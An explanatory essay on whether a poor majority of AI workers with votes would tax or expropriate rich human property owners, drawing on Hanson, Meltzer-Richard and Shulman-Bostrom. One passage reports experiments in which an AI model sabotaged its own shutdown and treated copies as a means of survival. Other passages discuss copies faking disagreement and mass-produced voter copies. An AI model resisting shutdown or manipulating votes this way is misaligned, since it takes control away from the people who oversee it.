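# Would a poor AI majority take the property of rich humans? Redistribution models and the record of paid and unpaid reform

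## Poor AI workers, rich human owners, and how property changes hands

Political economy is the study of how power and wealth shape each other, including who makes the rules about property and who gains from them. One of its oldest subjects is the society in which most people are poor, a few are rich, and the poor have the votes or the numbers to take what the rich own. Examples include tenants and landlords, serfs and nobles, and slaves and planters. Since the 1990s, a few economists and philosophers have described a similar future society in which AI systems would be the poor majority and humans the rich minority.

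In this scenario, AI workers are AI systems that earn an income, can hold property and have interests of their own. They do almost all the work and vastly outnumber people. Each earns a subsistence wage, which just covers what a worker needs to exist, such as food and shelter for a human or hardware and energy for an AI. The humans are rentiers, who live on rent, interest and dividends instead of work. The workers would have an obvious reason to want some of the humans' property. In many past reforms, a poor majority, or a government acting for one, ended the claims of rich owners. Some of those owners received close to full value and others received nothing, a difference that matters a good deal to humans who expect to be the rich minority.

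### Copying and the subsistence wage

A new human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, so a high wage can last a long time before extra workers bring it down. Software workers can be added without that delay. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out the consequences for "uploads", which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Later writers have applied the argument to AI in general.

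Hanson's example is an upload who practises contract law. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would have a life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a gift, because a lender can pay for the hardware and be repaid from the copy's earnings. The copy enters the market as a fully trained lawyer and lowers the wage slightly. Another copy is worth making as long as the wage exceeds the minimum, so copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. It would make little difference if most uploads refused, since a few willing ones could fill the whole profession.

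That figure might still allow a comfortable life, if copying stopped because no capable upload thought another copy worth making at the going rate. Hanson doubted that this limit would hold, because minds that accept hard lives would make the most copies and lenders would seek them out. Within a few rounds of copying, such minds would dominate the population. Even then, he expected spending that makes workers more productive to continue and frills to disappear, so their lives would not be the poorest imaginable.

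In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson broke the resulting wage into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two good candidates to compete for the work. With a million copies, the training cost per copy is close to zero, so the wage is about the cost of the hardware.

A formal version appears in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a growth model in which machine labour can replace human labour one for one. Investors there put money into machine workers until the return equals what they could earn elsewhere. In slightly simplified notation, the yearly wage w then settles at

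w = (i + d) × P

where P is the price of the hardware that runs one worker, i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which the hardware gets cheaper. An investor who buys a machine for P gives up interest of i × P and loses a further d × P as prices fall. The wage has to cover both, and competition between investors stops it from covering more. Suppose the hardware costs 1,000, the interest rate is 5 percent and prices halve every two years, which makes d about 0.35. The wage is then about 400 a year, and two years later it is about 200. (The model leaves out energy and wear.) Total output meanwhile soars. With parameters that Hanson considered conservative, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent.

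The prospect of a large supply of AI agents is no longer very speculative. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Ten days later, it calculated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents built on efficient open models, according to its *Economic impact of AI* page. Those agents are not AI workers in the sense used here, since nobody pays them and they own nothing.

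A state might limit copying to keep wages from falling, and Hanson accepts that minimum wage laws could raise pay. A family of copies might also agree to limit its numbers, as a cartel limits output, but this works only while no rival family offers to work for less.

### Where the human income comes from

Human workers would compete in the same labour market. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. A person's wage there converges to the value of the computing power needed to replace that person. This wage need not be low. Restrepo shows that if computing power and labour are the only scarce inputs, total human wages end up at least as high as before. But output grows with the stock of computers while wages stay flat, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and nearly all income goes to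 the owners of computers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) reaches a harsher result for economies that also need something nobody can manufacture, such as land. As machine workers multiply, everyone bids for the same land, so real wages fall and landowners receive the gains. The two analyses differ on how well a human could live by working, but in both, work would supply a very small share of all income.

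Humans would live well, then, if they owned property. They start out owning everything, and in Hanson's growth model income per human can rise quickly even while wages collapse, provided humans keep a constant fraction of capital. They could do this by owning machines outright or by lending to machines that own themselves. A self-owning AI worker would spend all its earnings on hardware, power and debt, and much of that money would become income for humans.

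Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, welcome the prospect of humans as a "tiny elite" above trillions of digital workers. Their company, Mechanize, exists to bring about full automation. They compare this future with Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94 percent of the workforce and only the citizens, the other 6 percent, qualify for most welfare benefits, including minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month. The comparison fits the economics, but Qatar's migrants can't vote, so it doesn't show what AI workers would do if they could. A critic of Hanson's scenario at Econlib (2016) drew the opposite conclusion from the same picture, calling the humans "true rentiers" and expecting the far more numerous uploads to turn on them. Economists also apply the same models to a different question, that of poor humans facing the owners of AI, as in *Capital in the 22nd Century*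 (Trammell and Patel, 2025) and *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026).

### The political problem

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that if digital minds have moral status and form an enormous supermajority, ordinary democratic principles entitle them to "political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights".

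Suppose a state pays everyone the same basic income and AI workers qualify. As their numbers grow, the payment has to shrink, until it falls below what keeps a human alive and approaches what keeps an AI running. If the state instead spends its money where it buys the most life, nearly all of it goes to the AIs, because the sum that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year. More generous payments would not solve the problem, because a payment on top of the wage lifts a worker's income above its running cost, which makes more copies worth making. Shulman and Bostrom call the resulting claims "effectively insatiable".

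They do see room for a bargain. In a rich enough future, digital minds could get 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent, and humans might still find that nearly as good as having everything. They worry about keeping such a bargain once humans have become a small, slow minority. One of the possible remedies they raise is to change the voting rules so that people who make duplicates of themselves have to share a single vote with those duplicates.

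### What the scenario assumes

All of this rests on several disputed assumptions. One is that AI workers have interests, since a system that wants nothing has no use for property. Another is that those interests conflict with the human owners' interests, but designers might give AI workers interests that suit the humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility of building a majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold human property, and ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a mind's preferences to secure its consent.

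AI workers must also have legal standing. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that lawmakers should let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, because trade would give both sides a reason to remain peaceful. The current situation is closer to Restrepo's model, in which computing power is property and its owners collect what it earns.

This also assumes that no single AI can overpower everyone else, since such a system would have no need to vote, bargain or pay. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that a large group of property-holding AIs would have reason to leave human property alone, but makes an exception for a lone superintelligence. Assadi's personal estimate is a 5 to 10 percent chance of the runaway software improvement that might produce one. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that having many AIs would protect humans much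 either, because the AIs might recognise one another's property and leave humans out of the agreement.

*Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on worlds with many powerful AIs, lists "strong protection of property rights" among the circumstances in which owners of capital become very wealthy. The forecast of rich humans also assumes this protection, but a poor majority might not maintain it.

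### Four ways to lose property

In a hypothetical society of 99 AI workers and one human rentier, each worker has an income of 1 and the rentier has an income of 99. Total income is 198, so the human share of income, s, is 0.5. The median income is 1 and the mean is 1.98. For comparison, Trammell and Patel put capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20 to 40 percent.

Now suppose that in a population of a million, one is a human with an income of about 10,100 and the rest are AI workers with incomes of 1 each. The human is a hundred times richer than before, but the human share of total income, s, is only 0.01. The mean income is 1.01, so seizing all of the human's income and dividing it equally would raise each worker's income by only a hundredth. Shulman and Bostrom's bargain would leave humans with a hundredth of that 0.01 share.

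In the society of 100, the workers could get wealth from the human in four ways. One is a general tax, which falls on everyone by the same rule. If the tax takes 20 percent of every income and the state pays out the proceeds in equal shares, the human pays 19.8 and each worker pays 0.2. This raises 39.6 in total, or 0.396 a head, and leaves each worker with 1.196 and the human with just under 80. But the workers have given up a fifth of a wage that barely covers their running costs, so they now depend on the payout to stay in existence.

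A targeted tax falls on one named group. A 20 percent tax on human income alone raises 19.8, and each worker ends up with 1.2, almost the same as under the general tax. But the voters no longer pay the rate they choose, which removes a restraint on how high they set it. In practice, the two forms can be hard to tell apart. A tax on land rents applies the same rule to every landowner, but it falls only on humans if they hold all the land. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend taxing such rents for an unrelated reason, that taxing land does not shrink its supply.

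A buyout ends the owner's claim in return for payment. At an interest rate of 5 percent, property that yields 99 a year is worth 1,980. If the state takes it and gives the human bonds worth 1,980, the bonds pay 99 a year and the human is as rich as before. The workers gain control of the property but no income, unless they can make it yield more or find somebody else to pay for the bonds. Otherwise, they gain financially only to the extent that the state pays the owner less than the property is worth.

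Confiscation means taking property without paying for it. The Bolsheviks' nationalisation of Russian industry between 1918 and 1921, which Assadi cites, is an example. In the society of 100, confiscation would raise each worker's income to 2 if the property kept yielding as much as before. Expropriation is the broader term for any taking by the state or by force, paid or unpaid.

Owners can also lose their property by selling it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI entities to outbid humans for land and energy, and they expect humans to be tempted to sell. They suggest that limits on such sales may be necessary.

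The compensation rate measures where a reform falls between confiscation, at 0, and a full buyout, at 1. It is the real present value of what the owners received, divided by the market value of what they gave up. At a rate of 0.6, the human in the example holds bonds that pay 59.4 a year, and the workers gain the other 39.6, as they would from a permanent targeted tax of 40 percent.

The words "real" and "present" matter in that definition because inflation and delay reduce what compensation is worth. Suppose a state takes land worth 100 and pays with a bond for 100 that falls due in ten years without interest. At a real interest rate of 5 percent, the bond is worth 61 on the day of issue, so the rate is 0.61. If prices also rise by 10 percent a year, the rate is 0.24, although the owner is still legally due the full 100. Market value can also mislead, because land that everybody expects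 the state to seize sells for less, and an owner who receives that lower price in full has still lost the value that the threat removed. The price from before the threat is a better measure, where a record of it survives.

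## Voting models: how heavily a poor majority would tax a rich minority

AI workers with the vote could take human wealth through taxes rather than by force. Economists have a standard model of how high a tax a poor majority would choose. Applied to AI workers, it gives a very low tax in some cases and full confiscation in others, depending on humans' share of all income and on whether the voters have to pay the tax themselves.

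### The flat tax and the median voter

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) builds on work by Thomas Romer (1975) and Kevin Roberts (1977) on votes over a flat tax, which takes the same fraction of every income. In its model, the state pays all the revenue back in equal grants, so people with below-average incomes can gain from the tax and people with above-average incomes lose.

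Under majority rule, the median voter's preferred tax rate wins. A lower rate loses to it because the median voter and everyone poorer want at least the median voter's rate, and a higher rate loses because the median voter and everyone richer oppose it. Two parties that care only about winning will therefore both offer the median voter's preferred rate. Roberts showed that this holds as long as taxes never change the order of incomes.

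In Meltzer and Richard's model, the poorer half of voters stop short of making all incomes equal because they foresee that a higher tax would shrink the total income to be shared. People in the model choose how much to work. When the tax rises, those with jobs work less, and some people stop working and live on the grant it funds. Even a voter who does no work wants a tax below 100 percent, because nobody would work under a full tax and there would be no grant.

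Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), use a simpler version in which a tax at rate t destroys a fraction C(t) of total income through administrative costs, corruption and weaker incentives. The loss grows faster as the tax rises. With the convenient choice C(t) = t²/2, a 10 percent tax destroys 0.5 percent of income and a 50 percent tax destroys 12.5 percent.

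Let y be a voter's income and ȳ the mean income. The voter keeps (1 − t)y after tax and receives a grant of (t − t²/2)ȳ, which makes a total of

(1 − t)y + (t − t²/2)ȳ

Raising the tax by one point costs the voter a hundredth of y and adds about a hundredth of (1 − t)ȳ to the grant. The voter wants the tax to go up until these two amounts are equal, which gives

t* = 1 − y/ȳ

In the society of 99 AI workers and one human rentier, the median voter's income is 1 and the mean is 1.98, so the tax rate is 49.5 percent. Each worker keeps 0.505 of its wage and gets a grant of 0.737, which raises its income by 24 percent to 1.24. The human's income falls by 49 percent, from 99 to about 51. The workers receive only half of what the human loses, and the tax destroys the rest.

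In the society of a million, the median income is still 1 but the mean is only 1.01, so the tax is only about 1 percent. Each worker gains 0.005 percent and the human loses 1 percent, even though the human is 10,000 times richer than the median voter.

The gap between rich and poor matters little here because a flat tax also falls on the voters. A worker who votes for one more point of tax gives up a hundredth of its own wage, and gets back a hundredth of the mean income, less the damage. If the mean is only 1 percent above the wage, there is almost nothing to gain, and a small amount of damage is enough to cancel it. The general formula for a society with two groups is

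t* = (s − δ)/(1 − δ)

where s is the human income share and δ is the human share of the population. When humans are a tiny part of the population, δ is close to zero and the tax is roughly equal to s.

The rate voters choose also depends on how much damage the tax does, and an AI economy might not suffer the kind that Meltzer and Richard describe, in which people work less. Their model has no capital, so a tax can fall only on people who work. Human rentiers have no jobs to give up, and an AI worker that cut its hours could no longer pay for its hardware. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make redistribution easier for a similar reason: a state would no longer need to reward hard work. Most of the damage would have to come from lower investment or from owners moving their capital abroad. If a tax did a quarter of the damage assumed above, voters would choose a rate four times as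 high, up to a maximum of 100 percent. The rate would still be only 4 percent in the society of a million, but it would reach 100 percent in the society of 100.

### When the voters do not pay

Suppose now that the workers can vote for a tax on human income alone. If total human income is H, the state collects tH and loses (t²/2)H in damage. The workers pay nothing, so they want the rate that maximizes t − t²/2. That rate is 100 percent, and it doesn't depend on s.

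The table compares the two taxes in a society of a million with one human, for different values of s.

| Human income share | General tax rate | Worker's gain | Targeted tax rate | Worker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.005% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.6% | 100% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 405% | 100% | 450% |

When s is 0.01, a targeted tax is worth a hundred times as much to each worker as a general one. The gain is still only half a percent of a wage, which a worker might not think worth fighting for, though it is a lot to somebody with no other spare income. When s is 0.9, the human loses nearly everything under either tax.

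The 100 percent rate depends on how much damage the example assumes the tax does. Acemoglu and Robinson state the result more generally: a majority that doesn't pay a tax will choose the rate that raises the most revenue. This rate is at the top of the Laffer curve, which shows revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate goes up. If the tax did four times as much damage as in the example, revenue would peak at a rate of 25 percent. They also examine a flat tax whose proceeds go only to the poor, which makes little difference when the rich are few. In the society of 100, excluding the human from the grant would raise the tax only from 49.5 to 50 percent, a much smaller effect than exempting the workers from the tax.

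A tax can target humans in practice without mentioning them. Many income taxes exempt income up to a threshold. If that threshold equaled an AI worker's wage, AI workers would pay nothing, even though the same rule applied to everyone. Deductions for running costs could have the same effect. A company can deduct the electricity its servers use, but a person usually can't deduct the cost of food. If an AI worker could deduct its hardware and energy as business expenses, its taxable income would be close to zero, and a flat tax would fall almost entirely on humans.

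Meltzer and Richard defend the flat tax as an approximation, citing studies that found that overall tax rates in the United States were roughly constant across incomes and that most redistribution there and in Britain came through government payments. The states in those studies needed the middle class's money, and a state with a small s would similarly need to tax AI wages to pay for its courts and roads, since human income would be too small. But nothing in the model stops voters from adding a second tax that only humans pay.

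One technical reason to assume a single tax rate and equal grants is that without such limits, there may be no proposal that can't be outvoted. Under a targeted tax of 100 percent in the society of 100, the workers share 49.5, or 0.5 each. The human could instead offer 0.6 each to 50 of the workers and nothing to the rest, which would give them 51 votes together and leave the human with 69. The other 49 workers could respond by recruiting two of those 50 and proposing to confiscate everything and split it among the 51 of them, for 0.97 each. The human could then offer a little to the 48 workers left out of that deal and more than 0.97 each to two of the others. This could go on forever. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid the problem by assuming that all the poor receive the same payment. For a human rentier, constantly changing deals might be safer than a vote in which every AI worker is on the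 same side, though still hardly secure.

### Where the human share would go

If the tax is general, its weight depends largely on the human share of income, s. For rentiers, s is the share of all income that goes to property multiplied by the share of property that humans own. These two shares could move in opposite directions.

Economists mostly expect property's share of income to rise. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI software grows faster than the machines it runs on. Computers and robots become the bottleneck, and their share of income approaches 100 percent. The property in this model is machines, which investors can build more of.

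Owners of land and some sources of energy, by contrast, gain as workers multiply, an argument that goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Suppose one labourer can produce output worth 10 on a site. If the labourer is paid 4, the owner can charge a rent of 6. If abundant labour lowers the wage to 1, the rent rises to 9. Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income today, according to Trammell and Patel. They presume that this share would approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but think it may stay low for a long time before that.

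If humans still owned the land and energy at that point, s would be close to 1 and even a general tax would take almost everything, especially since taxing land does so little damage.

But humans might own much less by then. In a published reply to Trammell and Patel's essay, a reader argues that the human share of capital will probably fall to roughly zero. Rapid technical change creates new kinds of capital, and outside investors can't easily buy a piece of each because they don't know which will succeed. AIs would know more than humans about the new industries and would capture much of the gain. Similarly, Europe's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but industrialists overtook it within a century or two, in many countries without violence.

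Even small repeated losses would add up quickly in a fast-growing economy. Suppose that humans lose a tenth of their share of property each time the economy doubles. They would lose half of their share after between six and seven doublings. That would take about 108 years at 4.3 percent growth, the starting rate in Hanson's growth model, but about 12 years at the 45 percent rate the model reaches with machine workers.

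This argument works only if some AIs earn more than a subsistence wage, because an AI worker that spends everything on hardware and power can't buy any capital. The new owners would have to be AIs that are founders, managers or investors. Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to whoever starts out rich and saves the most, and they assume these will be people. For everyone else, it may not matter much whether the owners are people or AIs. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for a country's population, gains kept by autonomous AIs are the same as gains that go to foreign owners.

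Rich AIs would also change the vote, because under a general tax the median voter's preferred rate depends on the total income of the rich, human and AI. Suppose humans receive 1 percent of income, rich AIs receive 60 percent, and poor AI workers share the remaining 39 percent. The workers would choose a tax of about 61 percent, and humans would pay it too. A falling s protects humans from a general tax only if the income they lose goes to the poor majority. But rich AIs would have their own reasons to oppose heavy taxes, and humans would no longer be the only target.

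### Grants, copies and Hanson's prediction

The model also assumes a fixed population, but the grants would lead to more copies, a problem Shulman and Bostrom raised about a basic income. In the society of 100, each worker has 1.24 after the vote and running costs of only 1, which leaves 0.24 that could go toward making copies.

If wages and the human's income stayed the same, more copies would mean a lower general tax on the human. If the number of workers rose from 99 to 990, s would fall to 0.09 and a new vote would cut the tax from 49.5 to 9 percent. With 9,900 workers, it would be 1 percent. Under a targeted tax, the rate would remain at 100 percent and each worker would get a smaller share of the same sum. The human's income would probably not stay the same, however, since more workers would bid up the rents on any land the human owned.

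Workers who expected this would have less reason to vote for grants, or would want to limit copying first. Shulman and Bostrom suggest such limits for any beings that can reproduce so quickly. Whoever makes a new mind might have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or the state might issue a limited number of permits.

Hanson expects little redistribution in most of such a world, more because of custom than voting. His blog post *Em Redistribution*, written while he was finishing his book *The Age of Em*, concerns "ems", his later name for uploads. He observes that societies redistribute to reduce only a few kinds of inequality. They pay a lot of attention to income differences between families in the same country at the same time, do much less about differences between countries or generations, and mostly leave differences between siblings to parents. In the United States, he writes,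 inequality between families is only a third as large as inequality between siblings.

Ems would belong to clans, each made up of the copies of one person. Hanson expects each clan to deal with inequality among its own members, and expects cities of ems to do little for one another. That leaves inequality between the clans in a city. Clans would differ enormously in size, but today nobody taxes large families to help small ones, or large firms to help small firms. Individual incomes would differ much less, because most ems would earn close to a subsistence wage. There would be little for a welfare system to even out. (Hanson adds that large and expensive wars might lead to more redistribution, as they seem to have done in the past.)

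The voting model also predicts little redistribution in a society made up only of ems, since the median income would be close to the mean. But if humans belong to the same welfare system, Hanson expects money to flow from humans to ems overall, because a typical em would be financially poorer than the poorest human. The system might reduce these transfers by taking account of how little an em needs to live on. But it might then also encourage or even require humans who ask for help to become ems, because ems are cheaper to support.

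Hanson also notes that redistributive taxes based on individual income would move money from the descendants of less successful humans to the descendants of the most successful ones. This is because the largest clans would descend from the few humans whose minds were most in demand, and most members of those clans would be poor.

His argument from custom is weaker for humans. States today redistribute within countries and not between them, so much would depend on whether humans and ems were citizens of the same state. Humans who kept their own state and welfare system would be like a rich country today, which gives foreigners very little. Their property would be safer if it were also located in that state.

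### Why the poor might tax less

More unequal democracies do not reliably redistribute more. Economists have proposed several explanations for why poor majorities don't tax the rich more heavily, but most of these explanations would apply less well to AI workers.

One reason a poor majority may not tax the rich heavily is that poor people hope to become rich. In *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, Benabou and Ok (2001) asked whether most voters could rationally expect to earn more than the average, and found that they can. Suppose three voters have incomes of 10, 20 and 60, so the mean is 30 and the middle voter is below it. Next year they expect to earn 20, 32 and 38. The mean is still 30, but the middle voter now expects to be above it and will oppose a redistributive tax that starts next year.

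This requires expected income to rise quickly at the bottom of the scale and slowly at the top, as it does here. It also requires the tax rate to stay fixed for some time, since a voter who could change it every year would vote for a high tax now and a low one later. The actual distribution stays unequal because a few people are lucky and do much better than they expected. In one of Benabou and Ok's examples, three-quarters of the population earn less than the mean today, yet two-thirds expect to earn more than the mean in the next period.

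The argument also depends on voters not minding risk too much. Incomes can fall as well as rise, so a tax that pays for grants also serves as insurance against a fall. Using American data, Benabou and Ok found that people with expected incomes above the mean became a majority only over a horizon of about twenty years. They concluded that the wish for insurance probably outweighed the hope of a higher income.

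AI workers would have even less reason to hope for a higher income, because competition from copies keeps their wages at subsistence. They could also badly need insurance. Shulman and Bostrom describe a market in which hardware owners frequently delete obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones. A worker that expects to be deleted within a year would value a grant that keeps it running, and would care little about how much a tax would damage investment after that. Workers might still hope to rise if a few copies could become rich founders or investors, but each worker's chance would be very small.

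Capital flight is a more promising protection for human owners. If a state taxes capital heavily, investors may build their next factory somewhere else. Trammell and Patel expect this to become much easier with full automation. An investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries can respond to a tax in one by putting all new investment into the other. The low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if the return is 5 percent a year, and in less than a year if it is 100 percent. Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce and could go almost anywhere, including international waters and outer space.

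The threat of capital leaving would restrain a targeted tax as well as a general one, because voters lose revenue when capital leaves, but only while states compete for it. Trammell and Patel, who want to tax the rich, hope that AI might help governments monitor and enforce a common tax on capital. Human rentiers would have reason to fear this, especially if AI workers were the majority in every country and cooperated across borders.

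Owners of land can't use this threat. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracies will tax land more heavily than capital and can redistribute it more easily. A state can divide a large estate among farmers without much loss of output, while a factory is hard to divide and often produces less after the state takes it from owners who know how to run it. Human rentiers would lose that last protection, because AI workers would already be managing the factories and little knowledge would leave with the owners.

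Voters may also divide over something other than income, such as religion or ethnicity. In one of Acemoglu and Robinson's models, a majority group taxes everyone at a flat rate and pays grants only to its own members. If the poor members of that group are less than half of all voters, a rich member can cast the deciding vote, and may prefer a lower tax. Human rentiers could rarely benefit, because they would be such a small part of any group that its poor members would almost always decide the tax rate.

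Divisions among AIs could even make humans worse off. In a hypothetical case, humans receive 1 percent of income and AI workers from one developer make up 60 percent of the population. If those workers vote for a flat tax and share the proceeds only among themselves, the formula gives a rate of about 41 percent instead of 1 percent. Their main target would be the other AI workers, many of whom could no longer cover their running costs, but humans would pay the same rate.

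Finally, the rich may have more influence than their votes alone give them, through lobbying, campaign money or control of the media. A simple median-voter model gives human losses no weight. If politicians gave a dollar of human income half the weight of a dollar of AI income, the general tax in the society of 100 would fall from 49.5 to about 25 percent, and the targeted tax from 100 to 50 percent. With equal weights, both taxes would be zero, because every tax destroys some income.

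So a moderate amount of influence could protect humans even from a targeted tax. They could more easily pay for this influence when s is large. If they had only 1 percent of all income, any sizeable group of AIs that wanted the tax could outspend them. They would also depend on AI lobbyists, journalists and officials to make their case, although human lobbyists on ordinary salaries already do this for the rich. Where every copy has a vote, a rich human might do better to spend the money on copies of minds that oppose the tax.

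## Who would vote when voters can be copied

The tax that a majority chooses depends on who counts as a voter. States can list human voters fairly easily because each human has one body, takes many years to reach voting age and can't merge with another. A software worker could make a thousand copies of itself in the morning and delete them by the evening. The decision about which of them can vote could matter more to human owners than the human share of income or the damage done by taxes.

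### Counting minds that split and merge

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could be a person in the political sense even if it felt nothing. Their test comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who defined a citizen as anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life to pursue. They don't think current systems pass, but a system that did would have a right to vote. But "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are easy to count, and an artificial person could split into duplicates, merge them back into one agent or restart from a saved copy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is any clear answer to how many persons such a system contains, and leave open how many votes it should have.

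*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes three main options in AI welfare research for which unit to count: the model, which is the trained network itself; the persona, a stable character that the model plays; and the instance, a single running copy. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that one model may host several kinds of minds, in which case no single unit would be right for all of them.

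A hypothetical country has 10 million humans and three AI models. Each model has 1,000 personas, and each persona runs as 100,000 instances. The AIs would have three votes if each model got one, 3,000 if each persona did, and 300 million if each instance did.

| Unit that gets a vote | AI votes | Human share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | more than 99.99% |
| Persona | 3,000 | 99.97% |
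| Instance | 300 million | 3.2% |

Humans choose the tax under the first two rules, and AI workers choose it under the last. No fact about the machines determines which rule is correct, so whoever writes the electoral law largely decides the outcome.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) face a similar problem in deciding which AI to hold liable for harm, and they propose counting sets of goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either succeeds, they will pass assets and blame back and forth, and the law has to treat them as one agent.

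Some evidence suggests that AI systems can resemble the second pair. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. This suggests they treated other copies as a way of surviving.

Counting AIs by their goals makes sense for punishment, which has to fall on something that will change its behaviour in response, but it works less well for voting. Human twins who agree about everything still get two votes, because each has a life that the government can make better or worse. Counting by goals would also be hard to apply. Arbel and colleagues point out that a swarm may combine models from several companies, that an agent may have all its parts replaced over time, and that outsiders have to infer an agent's goals from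 its behaviour. If extra votes depended on having different goals, copies would have a reason to fake disagreements.

### A vote for every instance

The best argument for giving each instance a vote is that each may have its own welfare. Bostrom and Shulman hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If so, a copy has as much at stake in an election as the original, and it can be deleted while the original survives.

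But this rule would let people manufacture votes. Imagine 100,000 voters are deciding on a tax on computer hardware, with 50,400 in favour and 49,600 against. One of the opponents is an AI worker at a firm that owns a lot of hardware. On election day the firm makes 1,000 copies of this worker and deletes them after they vote. The tax now fails by 50,600 votes to 50,400. If a worker costs 400 a year to run, as in the earlier example based on Hanson's growth model, the 1,000 copies cost about 1,100 for the day.

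Requiring voters to have existed for a year wouldn't solve the problem. A copy with a job earns enough to cover its running costs, so a firm with enough work could keep 1,000 loyal voters at no extra expense.

A human rentier could use the same tactic. In the society of 100, the human could defeat the general tax by running 99 copies of a sympathetic AI for one day. This would cost the human about 0.27, compared with 48 for the tax. But the copies might not stay sympathetic, since a voter facing deletion that evening has a strong reason to support a grant that would keep it running. The human would need minds that reliably oppose the tax even when it would benefit them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a given cause, a state must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds.

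The other side could also make copies, so the election would become a spending contest. Human rentiers would do well against workers on a subsistence wage and badly against rich AI founders and investors.

### One vote for each lineage

Under the shared vote that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for duplicates, the firm's worker and its 1,000 copies would each hold 1/1,001 of a vote. The opposition would still have 49,600 votes, so the tax would pass and the firm would have wasted its 1,100. Merging copies would cause no difficulty either, because their fractions would be added together.

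Deletion is harder to deal with. If a deleted copy's fraction of a vote goes back to the surviving copies, copies can gain voting power by deleting those that disagree with them. If the fraction disappears, an employer can weaken a lineage by deleting its members.

Copies also grow apart, and after a few years in different jobs, two of them might have as little in common as two human siblings. It would then seem unfair to give each a thousandth of a vote because they share an origin. A state could let copies earn a full vote as they diverged, but firms would then make copies that diverged quickly. Firms could also train 1,000 slightly different minds from the start and call each one an original.

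Even if the rule worked perfectly, it would only stop people from creating a majority by copying voters. In the society of a million, if the AI workers descended from 1,000 originals, they would still outvote the human by 1,000 to one.

Changing how votes are counted can't remove the need to control who gets a vote. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that, if voters may rank the options in any order, no voting rule can treat all the options alike while also ensuring that nobody gains by voting under extra names and nobody does better by staying at home. Giving up equal treatment of the options can help. For example, a state could keep its existing tax unless every voter wanted to change it. Extra copies would then be useless, since a single objection would block the change. But every human and every AI worker would have a veto, so the existing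 tax might last forever.

### Limits on copying

A state could instead limit copying, using the bonds or permits that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for controlling the cost of a basic income. They argue that humans would accept similar limits in similar circumstances. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would soon restrict how fast they could do it, or the welfare system would go bankrupt.

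Limits on new copies let every existing mind keep a full vote. But they restrict a freedom that most people consider basic, and they have to start early because they can't undo a majority that already exists. Whoever issues permits for new copies also chooses much of the future electorate.

To enforce limits on copying, a government would have to know what is running on privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, and suggest AI inspectors that examine a machine, report any crime and then erase their memory of everything else. They would also allow a state to limit the political power of illegally made copies. Otherwise a lawbreaker could keep the extra votes after paying the fine. But a mind would then have fewer rights because of something its creator did.

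### Property and contracts without votes

AI workers could have the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, but no vote. Arbel and colleagues design a legal form for this called the "A-corp", which is a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and make contracts in its own name. Humans would keep the vote and could tax the company, license it or ban it from some industries.

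Giving AIs market rights but no votes would suit human rentiers best, because the poor majority could not vote to tax them. It also fits existing law. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that corporations can sue but not vote, and that letting them vote would give several votes to the people who control them. *Personhood for digital minds is good*, a LessWrong essay, favours market rights without votes for now, because nobody has the tools to stop "sybil attacks", in which one party poses as many. It would let AIs lobby, as corporations do, but admits that this could produce more coalitions seeking favours from the state. Wealth can also bring political power in other ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports property and contract rights but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving AIs more legitimate power.

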